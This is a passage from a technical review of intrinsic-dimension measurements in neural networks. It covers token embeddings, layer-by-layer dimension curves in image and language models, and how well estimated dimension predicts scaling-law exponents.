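*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the hypothesis at each token by counting how many other tokens lie within a distance r of it. On a smooth manifold of dimension d, a plot of the log of this count against log r is a straight line with slope d, as long as r is below the reach. If the slope changes significantly within that range, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

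Robinson and colleagues also test a looser hypothesis, which they call the fibre bundle hypothesis. It allows a space to be thin in some directions and long in others, like a piece of string. Around a point inside the string, the count grows as r³ at short distances and as r at distances beyond the string's thickness, so the slope falls. They reject this hypothesis too if the slope rises with distance, as it would for a point on a thread that leads into a ball.

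They applied the tests to four openly available models. The table gives the number of tokens for which the tests reject each hypothesis, and the median dimension estimated from the slope at small and at large radii.

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle (small, large radius) | Median dimension (small, large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
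| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand. One rejection would be enough in principle to refute the hypothesis, because it is about every point. At their significance level of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections among GPT-2's tokens, but they adjust for the number of tests, and the smallest p-value for each model is below one in a million. Failure to reject the hypothesis at the remaining tokens is not evidence for it.

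A rejection rules out only a manifold with the assumed reach. Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller, a sharply curved manifold could still fit. Their theorem also applies to small balls, but 50,000 points in dozens of dimensions have no close neighbours. A change in slope might therefore reflect a change in token density rather than a break in the manifold.

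They see the variation in local dimension as further evidence that the embeddings as a whole are not one manifold. A union of manifolds with different dimensions, as Brown and colleagues propose for images, would also produce such variation.

The results depend strongly on the model. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, but their median dimensions at small radii are 4,096 and 48, and the tokens for which the test rejects the hypothesis follow different patterns. Llemma's value equals the full width of its embeddings, as if the closest tokens pointed in unrelated directions. Because the vocabularies are the same, the differences must come from training.

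Robinson and colleagues suspect that some irregular points are tokens with several meanings, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. They also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings carry over to the output of a typical transformer. They therefore predict that prompts containing such tokens will get less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

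### Dimension zero, and dimension at a finite scale

Schulte and Rügamer point out that any set of token embeddings strictly has dimension zero, because a vocabulary is finite. A small enough ball around any token contains no other token. As the radius r shrinks further, the ball's probability P(r) stays fixed at the probability of that token while log r keeps falling, so the ratio log P(r)/log r goes to 0. For a vocabulary of 50,257 equally common tokens, the ratio is at most 0.78 at r = 10^−6 and 0.05 at r = 10^−100.

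The set of possible images of a given size is also finite, since each pixel can take only 256 values. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the result nevertheless doesn't carry over to images, because light varies continuously and storing it as numbers is an approximation, whereas words are discrete to begin with.

A finite set can still have a meaningful dimension if it is measured over a range of radii instead of in the limit as the radius goes to zero. A million dots in a regular grid on a unit square are about 0.001 apart. At radii well below this spacing, a ball around a dot contains only that dot, so the dimension is 0. Doubling the radius from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the number of dots in the ball from about 314 to about 1,257, a factor of 4, so the dimension is 2. The second value is the useful one, and it holds over a wide range of scales. Similarly, the untransformed letter pictures of Pope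 and colleagues are a finite set of shapes with dimension 0, but the MLE gives 3.2.

Token embeddings lack such a stable range. GPT-2's median estimate falls from 389 at small radii to 14 at larger ones, and the estimates for the other three models fall by at least a factor of eight. A dimension for a vocabulary therefore means little without the distance at which it applies.

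## Measurements inside networks, layer by layer

Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension d at each layer of a network and plot the estimates against depth. Most published curves rise over the early layers and fall later. The curves come from very different networks and data, which suggests a common cause, but that cause may not be a change in intrinsic dimension.

### Image classifiers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured such curves for 14 convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The networks were AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets, all of which classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of the seven largest categories, they passed 500 images through a network and applied TwoNN to the complete activation vectors of selected layers. They averaged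 the seven estimates for each layer.

In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about a fifth to two fifths of the way through, then fell to roughly ten at the output. The curves of networks with very different numbers of layers nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth. AlexNet's curve rose less. The peak values are uncertain because TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, and Ansuini and colleagues treat them as lower bounds. They are still far smaller than the layer widths, which reach 802,816 in VGG-16.

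The last hidden layer had the lowest estimate of any layer except the output. Estimates there, computed from about 2,000 training images from all the categories, ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, and better classifiers had lower ones. Their correlation with the top-5 error, the share of test images whose true category is not among the network's five best guesses, was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. The estimate is therefore a good predictor of accuracy, but the networks also differ in depth, width and design, so the correlation doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a classifier better.

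Ansuini and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the curve depends on learning. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the TwoNN curve was nearly flat. Training raised the estimates in the middle layers and lowered them in the last layers. They also trained a small network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Its estimates rose in the second half of the network, almost to the width of the output layer, whereas they fell when the same network was trained on the correct labels.

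The activations don't lie in a flat space of the estimated dimension. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18, but capturing 90 per cent of the variance took about 200 principal components. Ansuini and colleagues also generated random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same variances and correlations as the activations. TwoNN's estimate for these points was far higher and kept growing with the sample size, while its estimate for the real activations stayed low and stable.

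### Transformers for proteins, images and text

Researchers studying transformers have to choose how to turn each input's token vectors into one point. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each input and applied TwoNN to the averages.

They first studied ESM-2, a family of models that learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Across 25,299 proteins, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. After the first third of the network, the estimate dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end. The low value hardly depended on model size and was close to the range of 6 to 12 that Facco and others found in 2019 by comparing protein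 sequences directly, without a neural network.

The second family of models, Image GPT, reads a picture as a sequence of colours and predicts the next colour. For 90,000 ImageNet pictures, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 in the three model sizes. It then fell to about 22 roughly 40 per cent of the way through the network, and the two larger models had a second, lower peak after that.

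Valeriani and colleagues found that distances reflect meaning best where the estimate is low. In the protein models, they counted how many of each protein's ten nearest neighbours were distant relatives, with a common ancestor but very different sequences. The share was about 0.8 in the low stretch and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In Image GPT, the share of neighbours with the same label peaked near the dip, though it reached only 0.35 in the largest model. They suggest using the curve to choose a layer when no labels are available.

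In a test on CIFAR-10 images, Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging the tokens lowered the estimates but kept the shape of the curve. They averaged partly because the complete activation of an Image GPT layer can have 524,288 coordinates per picture, so finding the distances between 90,000 pictures required too much computation.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They cut 20-token excerpts from three text collections, 10,000 per sample, and kept only the last token's vector from each. They estimated d with Gride, choosing a range of neighbours over which the estimate was stable. This usually meant comparing roughly the 32nd neighbour with the 64th.

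The estimates were on the order of ten. In four of the models, they rose to a peak that began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, the estimates stayed low in every layer. They also found that the peak in Pythia grew during training.

Models that predicted text better tended to have an earlier peak. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average prediction error was 0.65. Better models also had somewhat higher peaks, but the correlation between peak height and error was −0.46, weak enough that it could be due to chance. The 15 combinations involve only five models, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent points would be.

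Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on each layer's activations to test what information the activations held. By the layers where the estimated dimension peaked, the classifiers were nearly at their best at spotting ungrammatical or incoherent sentences, but had become less accurate at recovering a sentence's length. Cheng and colleagues therefore associate abstract content with high estimates, whereas Valeriani and colleagues associate it with low ones.

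Both may be right, because they tested for content differently. A trained classifier can pick out one direction that carries meaning and ignore everything else that varies. Nearest neighbours reflect meaning only if it accounts for most of the distance between points. A layer that represents meaning along with many other things would do well on the classifier test and badly on the nearest-neighbour test, and would also have a high estimated dimension.

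### The choice of points

The estimate for a single network can change by more than a factor of ten with the choice of activation vectors. Sharma and Kaplan ran 10,000 texts through the smallest GPT-2, took the last token's vector from each, and got a dimension of 90 or more. The estimate stayed roughly flat after the first layer, without the rise and fall found in image classifiers. They then used the vectors from the 1,024 tokens of a single passage and got about 7. They conclude that one number may not describe the data manifold well, because its structure depends on scale.

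In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) measured intrinsic dimension in six language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimates peaked between 19.2 and 22.1, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. The MLE estimates peaked between 23.1 and 29.8 and fell to between 11.2 and 17.4 in the final layer. Mabrok infers that the models use only about 1 to 3 per cent of their width.

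One of the six is the GPT-2 model that Sharma and Kaplan studied. OpenAI first reported its size as 117 million parameters and later corrected this to 124 million.

| Study of the smallest GPT-2 | Activation vectors | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | Last tokens of 10,000 separate texts | 90 or more |
| Mabrok | Every token of random Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 in total | 19.2 at the peak |
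| Sharma and Kaplan | All 1,024 tokens of one passage | about 7 |

The choice of points affects the estimated dimension, as the turntable photographs show. The 72 views of one object have dimension 1. If we instead take one random view of each of 10,000 objects, each picture's nearest neighbours show other objects, and the estimate depends on how many ways objects can differ. With many views of a few objects, the nearest neighbours are views of the same object, and the estimate returns to 1.

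Mabrok's sample resembles the photographs of a few objects because tokens from one passage share much of their context. A token's two nearest neighbours may often come from its own passage or be the same word elsewhere, and either would lower the estimate compared with a sample of unrelated texts. The sample is also smaller, which usually lowers estimates of a high dimension, and it comes from Wikipedia instead of text like GPT-2's training data. Together, these differences could explain the gap between 19 and 90, but the two studies don't show how much each contributes.

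The agreement among Mabrok's six models is therefore weak evidence that language models share a dimension of about 20, because all six went through the same sampling procedure, which may have affected the result more than the models themselves did. With Sharma and Kaplan's estimate, the smallest GPT-2 would use at least 12 per cent of its width instead of 2.5 per cent. Mabrok also found that the dimension rises and then falls across the layers of a network where Sharma and Kaplan found it nearly constant.

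The sampling of texts can't be the only source of disagreement, because Cheng and colleagues also used the last tokens of 10,000 separate texts and got estimates on the order of ten in much larger models. Their excerpts were short, but a check on two of the models with 128 tokens gave very similar results. They compared much more distant neighbours than Sharma and Kaplan did, so the scale of measurement may explain part of the difference.

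### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rising part of these curves cannot show the intrinsic dimension at all. Their argument uses a property of most layers. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all pairs of inputs. In other words, f stretches distances by a factor of at most L. Multiplying by a matrix, replacing negative numbers with zero and taking averages all have this property. If a layer's function has the constant L, adding a skip connection gives a constant of at most L + 1. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, because the stretching factors multiply.

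Their lemma states that a Lipschitz function can't raise the pointwise dimension. The proof compares small balls before and after the layer. Every input within r/L of x ends up within r of f(x). The ball of radius r around f(x) therefore has at least as much probability as the ball of radius r/L around x. If P is the probability before the layer and Q the probability after it, then Q(r) ≥ P(r/L). Dividing the logarithms by log r, which is negative for small r, reverses the inequality:

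$$\frac{\log Q(r)}{\log r}\;\le\;\frac{\log P(r/L)}{\log r}.$$

As r shrinks to 0, the left side approaches the pointwise dimension after the layer. The right side approaches the pointwise dimension before it, because log r and log(r/L) differ only by the constant log L, which becomes negligible compared with log r. So the dimension after the layer is at most the dimension before it.

A layer can lower the dimension, for example by flattening a sheet onto a line, but it can't turn a line into a sheet. Some continuous curves do fill a square, but they aren't Lipschitz, because they stretch some tiny distances by arbitrarily large factors. Applying the lemma to one layer after another shows that the true dimension can only fall or stay the same with depth. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a consistent bias couldn't explain the rising curves either, because an estimate that was always too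 low by the same proportion would never rise.

They considered whether the rise might come from treating many kinds of image as one manifold. If the images form a union of manifolds, the lemma applies to each manifold separately, so the dimension of a single class can't rise either. They estimated the dimension separately for each of seven ImageNet categories in ResNet-34 and other convolutional networks, and the estimates still rose in the early layers.

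The theorem also implies that the true dimension of the images is at least as high as that of any middle layer. If the estimated peak of 100 to 120 is accurate, the images have at least that many dimensions, yet estimates made directly on the ImageNet pixels gave only 26 to 43. The pixel estimates may be far too low, though curvature or noise in the activations could also have inflated the peak.

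Schulte and Rügamer argue that token embeddings have dimension 0, and they extend this point to every layer of a language model. There are infinitely many possible prompts, but they can be listed in order because each is a finite sequence of tokens. The activation vectors in any layer can then be listed too, and any set that can be listed this way has pointwise dimension 0. An estimate above 0 therefore cannot be an estimate of the pointwise dimension.

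### Self-attention and single tokens

Self-attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens, complicates the argument because it replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum over the tokens, and the weights depend on products of the vectors. Schulte and Rügamer note that the standard version therefore has no single constant L that works for all inputs, as Kim and colleagues proved in 2021. They restrict the theorem to bounded sets of inputs, where such a constant does exist. This restriction matters little, because the proof uses only small balls around each point.

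The second complication is more serious for the published curves. The lemma compares a layer's complete output with its complete input, but studies of transformers usually follow a single vector per input, such as the last token's. That vector depends on the vectors of many tokens in the previous layer. Its dimension can't exceed the joint dimension of those vectors, but it can exceed the dimension of the same token's vector in the previous layer.

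Many image transformers add an extra token to each picture and use its final vector for classification. Before the first layer, the token's vector is the same for every picture, so its dimension is 0. After one layer of attention, it contains information about the picture, and its dimension can be as high as that of the pictures. A plot of its dimension by layer should therefore rise at first. Schulte and Rügamer use this token for their image transformers. The dimension of the averaged vectors that Valeriani and colleagues use can also rise between layers, because the average in one layer does not determine the average in the next.

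For these single-vector curves, the theorem implies only that no layer has a higher dimension than the original input. For the convolutional networks, where Ansuini and colleagues used complete activation vectors, it also implies that no layer has a higher dimension than the layer before it.

### What the estimates respond to

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for what does make the estimates rise. They tracked the last token's vector through the layers of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia for 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. The distances between neighbours grew with depth, and in the early layers they grew by similar amounts for near and distant neighbours. This pushes the ratios of the distances towards 1, which makes all the nearest-neighbour estimators give a high dimension.

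Suppose a typical point has its two nearest neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.2. A median ratio of 1.2 gives an estimated dimension of 3.8. If a layer adds 3 to both distances, the ratio falls to 4.2/4.0 = 1.05 and the estimate rises to 14.2. In the later layers, distant neighbours moved away slightly faster than near ones, so the ratios grew and the estimates fell a little.

They ruled out two possible causes of the growing distances. Every layer has the same width, 4,096, and the average angle between the vectors barely changed from layer to layer. But the vectors became longer, and their lengths followed the distances closely. Uniform lengthening can't explain the estimates, because it leaves the ratios between distances unchanged, so the growth has to be uneven.

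Schulte and Rügamer therefore measured how the variance is spread over different directions. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal components, and let pᵢ be the share of the total variance along the i-th one. They compute the entropy

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

S is log k if the variance is spread equally over k directions, and close to 0 if nearly all of it lies in one. The entropy therefore measures linear dimension, like the participation ratio. In the language models, convolutional networks and image transformers, it rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, closely following the dimension estimates. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the dimension curves as a sign of how evenly the variance is spread, and leave a formal connection between the two quantities to future work.

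Earlier experiments by Ansuini and colleagues show that this can't be the whole explanation. Their Gaussian points had the same variances as the activations of VGG-16, and hence the same entropy, but a much higher estimated dimension. The number of principal components that held 90 per cent of the variance followed a similar curve in trained and untrained networks, whereas the TwoNN curve was flat before training and humped afterwards. This number, like the entropy, measures linear spread, though the two aren't the same.

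The entropy and the estimate seem more likely to respond to a common cause. If a layer strengthens weak directions, the variance spreads over more directions and the entropy rises. Neighbours also begin to differ noticeably in those directions, so the estimated dimension rises.

### A strip that becomes a square

An estimate can rise even when the true dimension stays the same. Suppose a flat strip has length 1 and width 0.001, and a layer multiplies its width by 1,000 without changing its length. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and it turns the strip into a square. Both shapes have dimension 2, as the theorem allows.

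One can calculate the approximate average TwoNN estimate for a given number of points from the Poisson law, taking the edges into account.

| Number of points | Estimate for the strip | Estimate for the square |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With 100 points, nearest neighbours on the strip are about 0.005 apart, five times its width, so the strip is practically a line at that scale. The dimension estimate rises from 1.1 to 1.9 because the layer stretches the strip's thin direction enough to measure. With 10,000 points, the rise almost disappears.

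Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum requirement for future estimators, that estimates should never rise across Lipschitz layers. TwoNN fails this requirement on the strip with 100 points, although both of its values describe the data reasonably at the distances it compares. To meet the requirement there, a method would have to detect a width much smaller than the gaps between the points. The requirement is right for an estimator of the limiting dimension, but any measurement at a finite scale can fail it without being wrong.

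Ansuini and colleagues did a similar experiment with real images. Their small MNIST network had no initial rise, and they suspected that larger networks had one because photographs vary strongly in features that don't matter for classification, such as brightness. They therefore added a random amount of brightness to each digit, the same for every pixel. This adds one way for the images to vary, so it can't lower their true dimension. But it greatly stretches the set of images in one direction, and the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3.

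When they trained the network on these altered digits, it still classified about 98 per cent of them correctly, and its curve now rose in the first layers before falling. They concluded that early layers remove strong but irrelevant variation, so the remaining variation can affect the distances. This fits the theorem, since the layers reveal dimensions the images already had. It also fits the entropy curves, because removing one dominant direction leaves the variance more evenly spread.

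One way to test this account on other networks is to increase the sample. If the early layers only reveal thin directions, the estimate for the input should rise towards the peak as the points get closer together. Ansuini and colleagues varied the sample from 90 to 1,440 images in a VGG-16 they had retrained on computer-drawn objects, and the estimates were stable. But in ten dimensions, using 16 times as many points brings neighbours only about 1.3 times closer, so the range of scales was narrow. For the original digits, with an estimated dimension of 13, halving the distances would take about 8,000 times as many images.

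## Experiments that measure the dimension and the scaling exponent separately

A test of α ≈ 4/d needs an independent value of d. It also needs a constant chosen in advance, because almost any d can fit the observed exponent if the constant is free. Few experiments meet both conditions, and the ones that come closest use artificial tasks.

### Networks that imitate a random network

Sharma and Kaplan built a task in which they could set the number of variables. They used a "teacher" network with random weights and 20 inputs, and fixed all but k of the inputs at zero, for k from 2 to 19. They then trained "student" networks of many sizes to reproduce the teacher's output. They drew the other k inputs at random between −1/2 and 1/2 and kept generating new ones throughout training, so the students never ran out of data and their loss depended on their size.

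For each k, Sharma and Kaplan plotted the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the number of parameters N and fitted a straight line. The points for the largest students deviated from the line, apparently because training no longer found good weights for them. To avoid choosing by eye which points to exclude, Sharma and Kaplan fitted circles to different numbers of initial points in each plot and kept the set whose circle had the largest radius, since those points were closest to a straight line.

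The dimension d was estimated by applying TwoNN to 12,000 activation vectors from the last hidden layer of each trained student. The estimate rose by only about 10 per cent from the smallest student to the largest, so one value of d could describe each teacher. Across the teachers, 4/α was almost equal to d for both mean squared error and cross-entropy.

The constant 4 came from the argument about linear pieces, before the experiment. Sharma and Kaplan also tested whether it changes with the loss function as the theory predicts. If the loss is the p-th power of the error instead of its square, the theory gives α = 2p/d, so doubling p should double the exponent. For a teacher with d of about 7, the measured exponents followed this formula, which makes it less likely that the constant 4 was right only by luck.

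The agreement is worse if one uses the number of inputs k instead of the measured d. The fit gave k ≈ 5.48/α, so a teacher with 19 inputs had a 4/α of about 14. The measured d was also smaller than k. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that TwoNN may underestimate d because the inputs fill a cube, or that a random teacher may be too simple a function to make full use of all k inputs. If the teachers are too simple, d really is lower than k and the theory holds. But if TwoNN underestimates d, the true constant is larger than 4, and the underestimate makes it look closer to 4.

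To test whether the simplicity of random teachers explained the gap, Sharma and Kaplan generated 5,000 random teachers and kept the least linear one. They scored each teacher by varying one input at a time and measuring how well a straight line fitted the output. For selected teachers with up to nine inputs, the constant relating k to 1/α fell from 5.48 to 4.61, while the relation between d and 4/α hardly changed. The simplicity of random teachers therefore seems to explain much of the gap, although the two fits cover different ranges of k. Sharma and Kaplan also acknowledge that errors in d could favour the theory, because estimates are too low where the data are sparse, and a network can be less accurate there with little penalty.

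Bahri and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment for dataset size. They kept the student's size fixed and trained it on more and more examples from teachers with 2 to 9 inputs. The exponents closely matched 4/d, where d was the number of inputs. They did not estimate d because earlier estimates had come close to the input dimension. This makes d independent of the network, and the constant 4 was again fixed beforehand. But researchers report dimensions far above nine for language.

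The power law should also extend to larger networks when d is large, because halving the cell width takes 2^d times as many parameters. To test this, Sharma and Kaplan estimated the network size N at which the loss would fall to 0.006, a stand-in for the floor that real data impose on the loss. The logarithm of this size grew roughly in proportion to d. This adds little to the first result, however, because a loss of cN^(−4/d) reaches 0.006 at N = (c/0.006)^(d/4), whose logarithm is proportional to d as long as c stays about the same.

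### Adding teachers together

According to the theory, α can be larger than 4/d when a task splits into independent parts. Sharma and Kaplan tested this with two selected teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. They then built larger teachers by adding the outputs of smaller ones, each with its own inputs. Where a sum contained several three-input teachers, they used different ones, so that a student couldn't learn one and reuse it.

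| Teacher | Inputs | Dimension d | 4/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-input teacher | 3 | 2.98 | 3.3 |
| Six-input teacher | 6 | 5.31 | 4.9 |
| Two three-input teachers | 6 | about 6.0 | about 3.3 |
| Three three-input teachers | 9 | about 8.9 | about 3.3 |
| One of each | 9 | about 8.3 | about 4.9 |

The first two rows are measurements, and the others are the theory's predictions from them. The measurements approximately confirmed these predictions: the dimensions of the parts add up, but 4/α depends only on the largest of those dimensions.

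A student can achieve this by using a separate block of units for each part and adding the results in its last layer. If a student has N parameters split equally among three parts, and each part has a loss of A(N/3)^(−4/3), the total loss is 3A(N/3)^(−4/3), or about 13A·N^(−4/3). The constant is about 13 times as large as for a single part, but the exponent is the same. If the parts have three and six dimensions, the total is the sum of a term that falls as N^(−4/3) and one that falls as N^(−2/3). The second term shrinks more slowly, so it accounts for nearly all the loss in large networks.

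For the sum of three teachers, ten times as many parameters should reduce the loss by a factor of about 16, compared with only 2.8 if the exponent were 4/8.9.

A measured d well above 4/α is therefore compatible with the theory, and in this experiment the reason for the gap is known. But this also makes the theory harder to refute on natural data, because nobody knows which independent parts, if any, make up a task such as recognising photographs or predicting text. Hidden parts could explain any d that is too high. The demonstration also depends on the teacher's output being a plain sum. Sharma and Kaplan say it is less clear whether a network could find the parts if the total loss were not a sum.

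### Image classifiers

For their experiments on real images, Sharma and Kaplan needed networks small enough not to memorise the training set. They took the convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial and varied only its width. On CIFAR-10, 4/α matched the intrinsic dimension d of the final activations quite well.

This result is much weaker than the one from the teachers. By Sharma and Kaplan's formula for the number of parameters, the networks had about 5,400 to 70,000 parameters, a factor of 13. Over that range, an exponent of 0.3 would only halve the loss, and a curve this short can look like a power law without being one. The networks also overfitted. Even the smallest had a higher loss on test images than on training images, although the theory assumes unlimited data. Sharma and Kaplan stopped training when the test loss was lowest, and they say they don't know how to calculate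 the resulting error in α. They found similar exponents for the training loss and the error rate, which is somewhat reassuring. The power laws were less clear on MNIST, SVHN and a set of clothing pictures.

Sharma and Kaplan also point to measurements by other groups on CIFAR-10 with more powerful networks. One group found α of about 0.5 for the error rate, and another estimated d at about 8, which equals 4/0.5. As they say, the comparison isn't clean, because the two numbers come from different networks and α describes the error rate rather than the loss.

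Bahri and colleagues compared the dataset-size exponent with the estimated dimension d for two image networks, a four-layer convolutional network and a wide ResNet. They estimated d by averaging nearest-neighbour estimates that used two, three and four neighbours. The points from the teacher-student experiments lay along the predicted line, but Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship on the standard image datasets as "less clear".

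Two of their other experiments bear on what d should mean. Merging the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones didn't change the exponent, but adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. They conclude that the network learns the manifold of the input images whatever the classification task. Sharma and Kaplan instead define the data manifold by the features that the task needs, and one would expect a coarser task to need fewer. Bahri and colleagues did not report d for the merged categories, so d may also have stayed the same. They also found that widening the network while keeping the same images increased the exponent up to a certain width. The exponent thus depends partly on the network, and the theory can explain this only if d changes with width.

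### Language models: 90 against 53

For the smallest GPT-2, Sharma and Kaplan estimated from the model's activations that d was at least 90, whereas the formula d ≈ 4/α predicts about 53. They took α = 0.076 from an earlier study of similar language models. Their estimate of d did not depend on the loss curve, and they had fixed the constant 4 beforehand.

These numbers satisfy the inequality α ≥ 4/d but not the equality α ≈ 4/d. If d is 90, α must be at least 0.044, and the observed value is 0.076. Ten times as many parameters should therefore lower the loss by at least 10 per cent, and the observed exponent corresponds to a reduction of 16 per cent. But any d above 53 would also satisfy the inequality. Sharma and Kaplan write that it would have been more exciting to find α ≈ 4/d for language as well.

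They suggest that the structure of the transformer may complicate the relation, that the data manifold may have a special structure, or that the theory may be too simple in some other way. They also warn that residual connections and attention may scramble several manifolds together. The added teachers illustrate one possible special structure. If predicting text split into independent parts, and the largest had 53 dimensions, both measurements could be right, but there is no evidence of such a split.

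Errors in the estimator probably don't explain the gap, since TwoNN usually underestimates high dimensions, which would put the true d even further from 53. But the value of 53 is uncertain too, because the 2022 fit of α = 0.35 gives a 4/α of only about 11. The dimension of 90 would then be eight times 4/α instead of less than twice.

### Predicting a language model's exponent

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, went in the other direction and predicted exponents from an estimated d. They began by proving a bound for transformers that learn a function on a d-dimensional manifold. The function must be continuous with a smoothness β, which is 1 if the function changes at most in proportion to distance and smaller if it is rougher. With enough data, a transformer with N parameters can reach a squared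 error of order N^(−2β/d). Training on n examples adds an error of order N/n, because there are N parameters to determine. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the total is lowest when the two errors are about equal:

$$N^{-2\beta/d}\approx\frac{N}{n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N\approx n^{d/(2\beta+d)},\qquad \text{error}\approx n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

Havrilla and Liao set β = 1, so the exponent is 2/d for model size and 2/(2 + d) for dataset size. The model-size exponent is half that of Sharma and Kaplan, who assume a smoother function. Havrilla and Liao's theorem gives only an upper limit on the error and covers regression, not the cross-entropy loss of language models, but they treat the exponents as predictions in their experiments.

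They trained models with 125 million parameters on three collections: OpenWebText (web pages), a set of database code, and TinyStories (machine-written stories). They varied the amount of data over three orders of magnitude. The loss fell as a power of dataset size, with exponents between 0.10 and 0.15. To estimate d for each collection, they trained one model on all of it, took 32 random token vectors from the last layer for each test document, and applied the MLE with 20 neighbours to batches of 4,096 vectors. The predicted exponents were within 0.02 of the observed ones and mostly a little too high. TinyStories had the lowest estimated d and the steepest loss curve, as the theory requires.

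An error of 0.02 is large relative to the range of the observed exponents, which is only about 0.05. Guessing 0.125 for every dataset would have given errors of at most 0.025. For OpenWebText, the reported estimate of 15.6 predicts an exponent of 0.114, but any d between about 13 and 19 would have predicted an exponent within 0.02 of that. The order of the datasets is better evidence, but there were only three datasets.

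The agreement also depends on how Havrilla and Liao estimated d and which formula they used. Their model and the smallest GPT-2 are GPT-style networks of about the same size, and both studies used last-layer activations, but the estimates of d differ by a factor of almost six. The table combines each estimate with each formula for the dataset-size exponent.

| Estimate of d | α = 4/d | α = 2/(2 + d) |
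|---|---|---|
| 15.6 (Havrilla and Liao) | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 90 (Sharma and Kaplan) | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Only one of the four predictions lies in the observed range of 0.10 to 0.15. Havrilla and Liao measured d without using the loss curve, though on models of the same kind trained on the same text. But β = 1 is an assumption, and they say that a better estimate of the smoothness would probably improve their predictions.

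Model size is a harder test of Havrilla and Liao's theory. For GPT-2, a d of 15.6 gives a predicted exponent of 2/15.6, or 0.13, but the observed exponent is 0.076. Havrilla and Liao write that their predictions are too low, but this one is too high. The causes they suggest would also make the prediction too high, because the observed exponent would be too small if the largest models had too little training or if some of the loss came from text that nobody could predict. Their estimate of d also rose from 15.6 for a model with 410 million parameters to 20.0 for one with 12.8 billion. The predicted exponent would therefore fall from 0.13 to 0.10 along a single scaling curve, although the theory assumes one d for the whole curve.

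They also derive a relation between the two exponents that does not involve d. If α is the model-size exponent, the dataset-size exponent should equal α/(1 + α). For GPT-2, α = 0.076 predicts 0.07, and the observed value is 0.095. For the Chinchilla models of 2022, α = 0.34 predicts 0.25, and the observed value is 0.28. The relation works fairly well, but it does not test whether manifolds explain the exponents, because it follows from balancing an error of N^(−α) against one of N/n, whatever the cause of α. Under their formula α = 2/d, Chinchilla's model-size exponent would require a dimension of about 6, far below any of their estimates for text.

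### Mixture-of-experts transformers

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* extends this theory to networks that use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. The exponent 2β/d then applies to the number of parameters active for one token instead of the total number. The paper estimates d for TinyStories, WikiText and OpenWebText by applying the MLE to the middle-layer activations of a pretrained GPT-2. The networks that produced the loss curves therefore did not influence d, which is an improvement on estimating it from the same kind of model. However, d now describes GPT-2's representation of the text, and the paper calls it only a coarse proxy for the complexity of the data.

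The constant β is much less well controlled. The paper compares the observed exponents with predictions for a range of β. At d = 15, the predicted model-size exponent rises from 0.07 to 0.27 as β goes from 0.5 to 2, a range that would include most exponents seen in language models. The values of β inferred from model size and from dataset size also disagreed. The paper explains that the two curves reflect different sources of error, and it claims only that the observed and predicted exponents are of comparable magnitude. Its largest dataset was 800,000 tokens, 16 times the smallest, which is a short range for fitting a power law.

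The ranking of the datasets by d was as one would expect, with TinyStories lowest, but that comparison doesn't depend on the theory or its constant.

### Particle collisions with a known dimension

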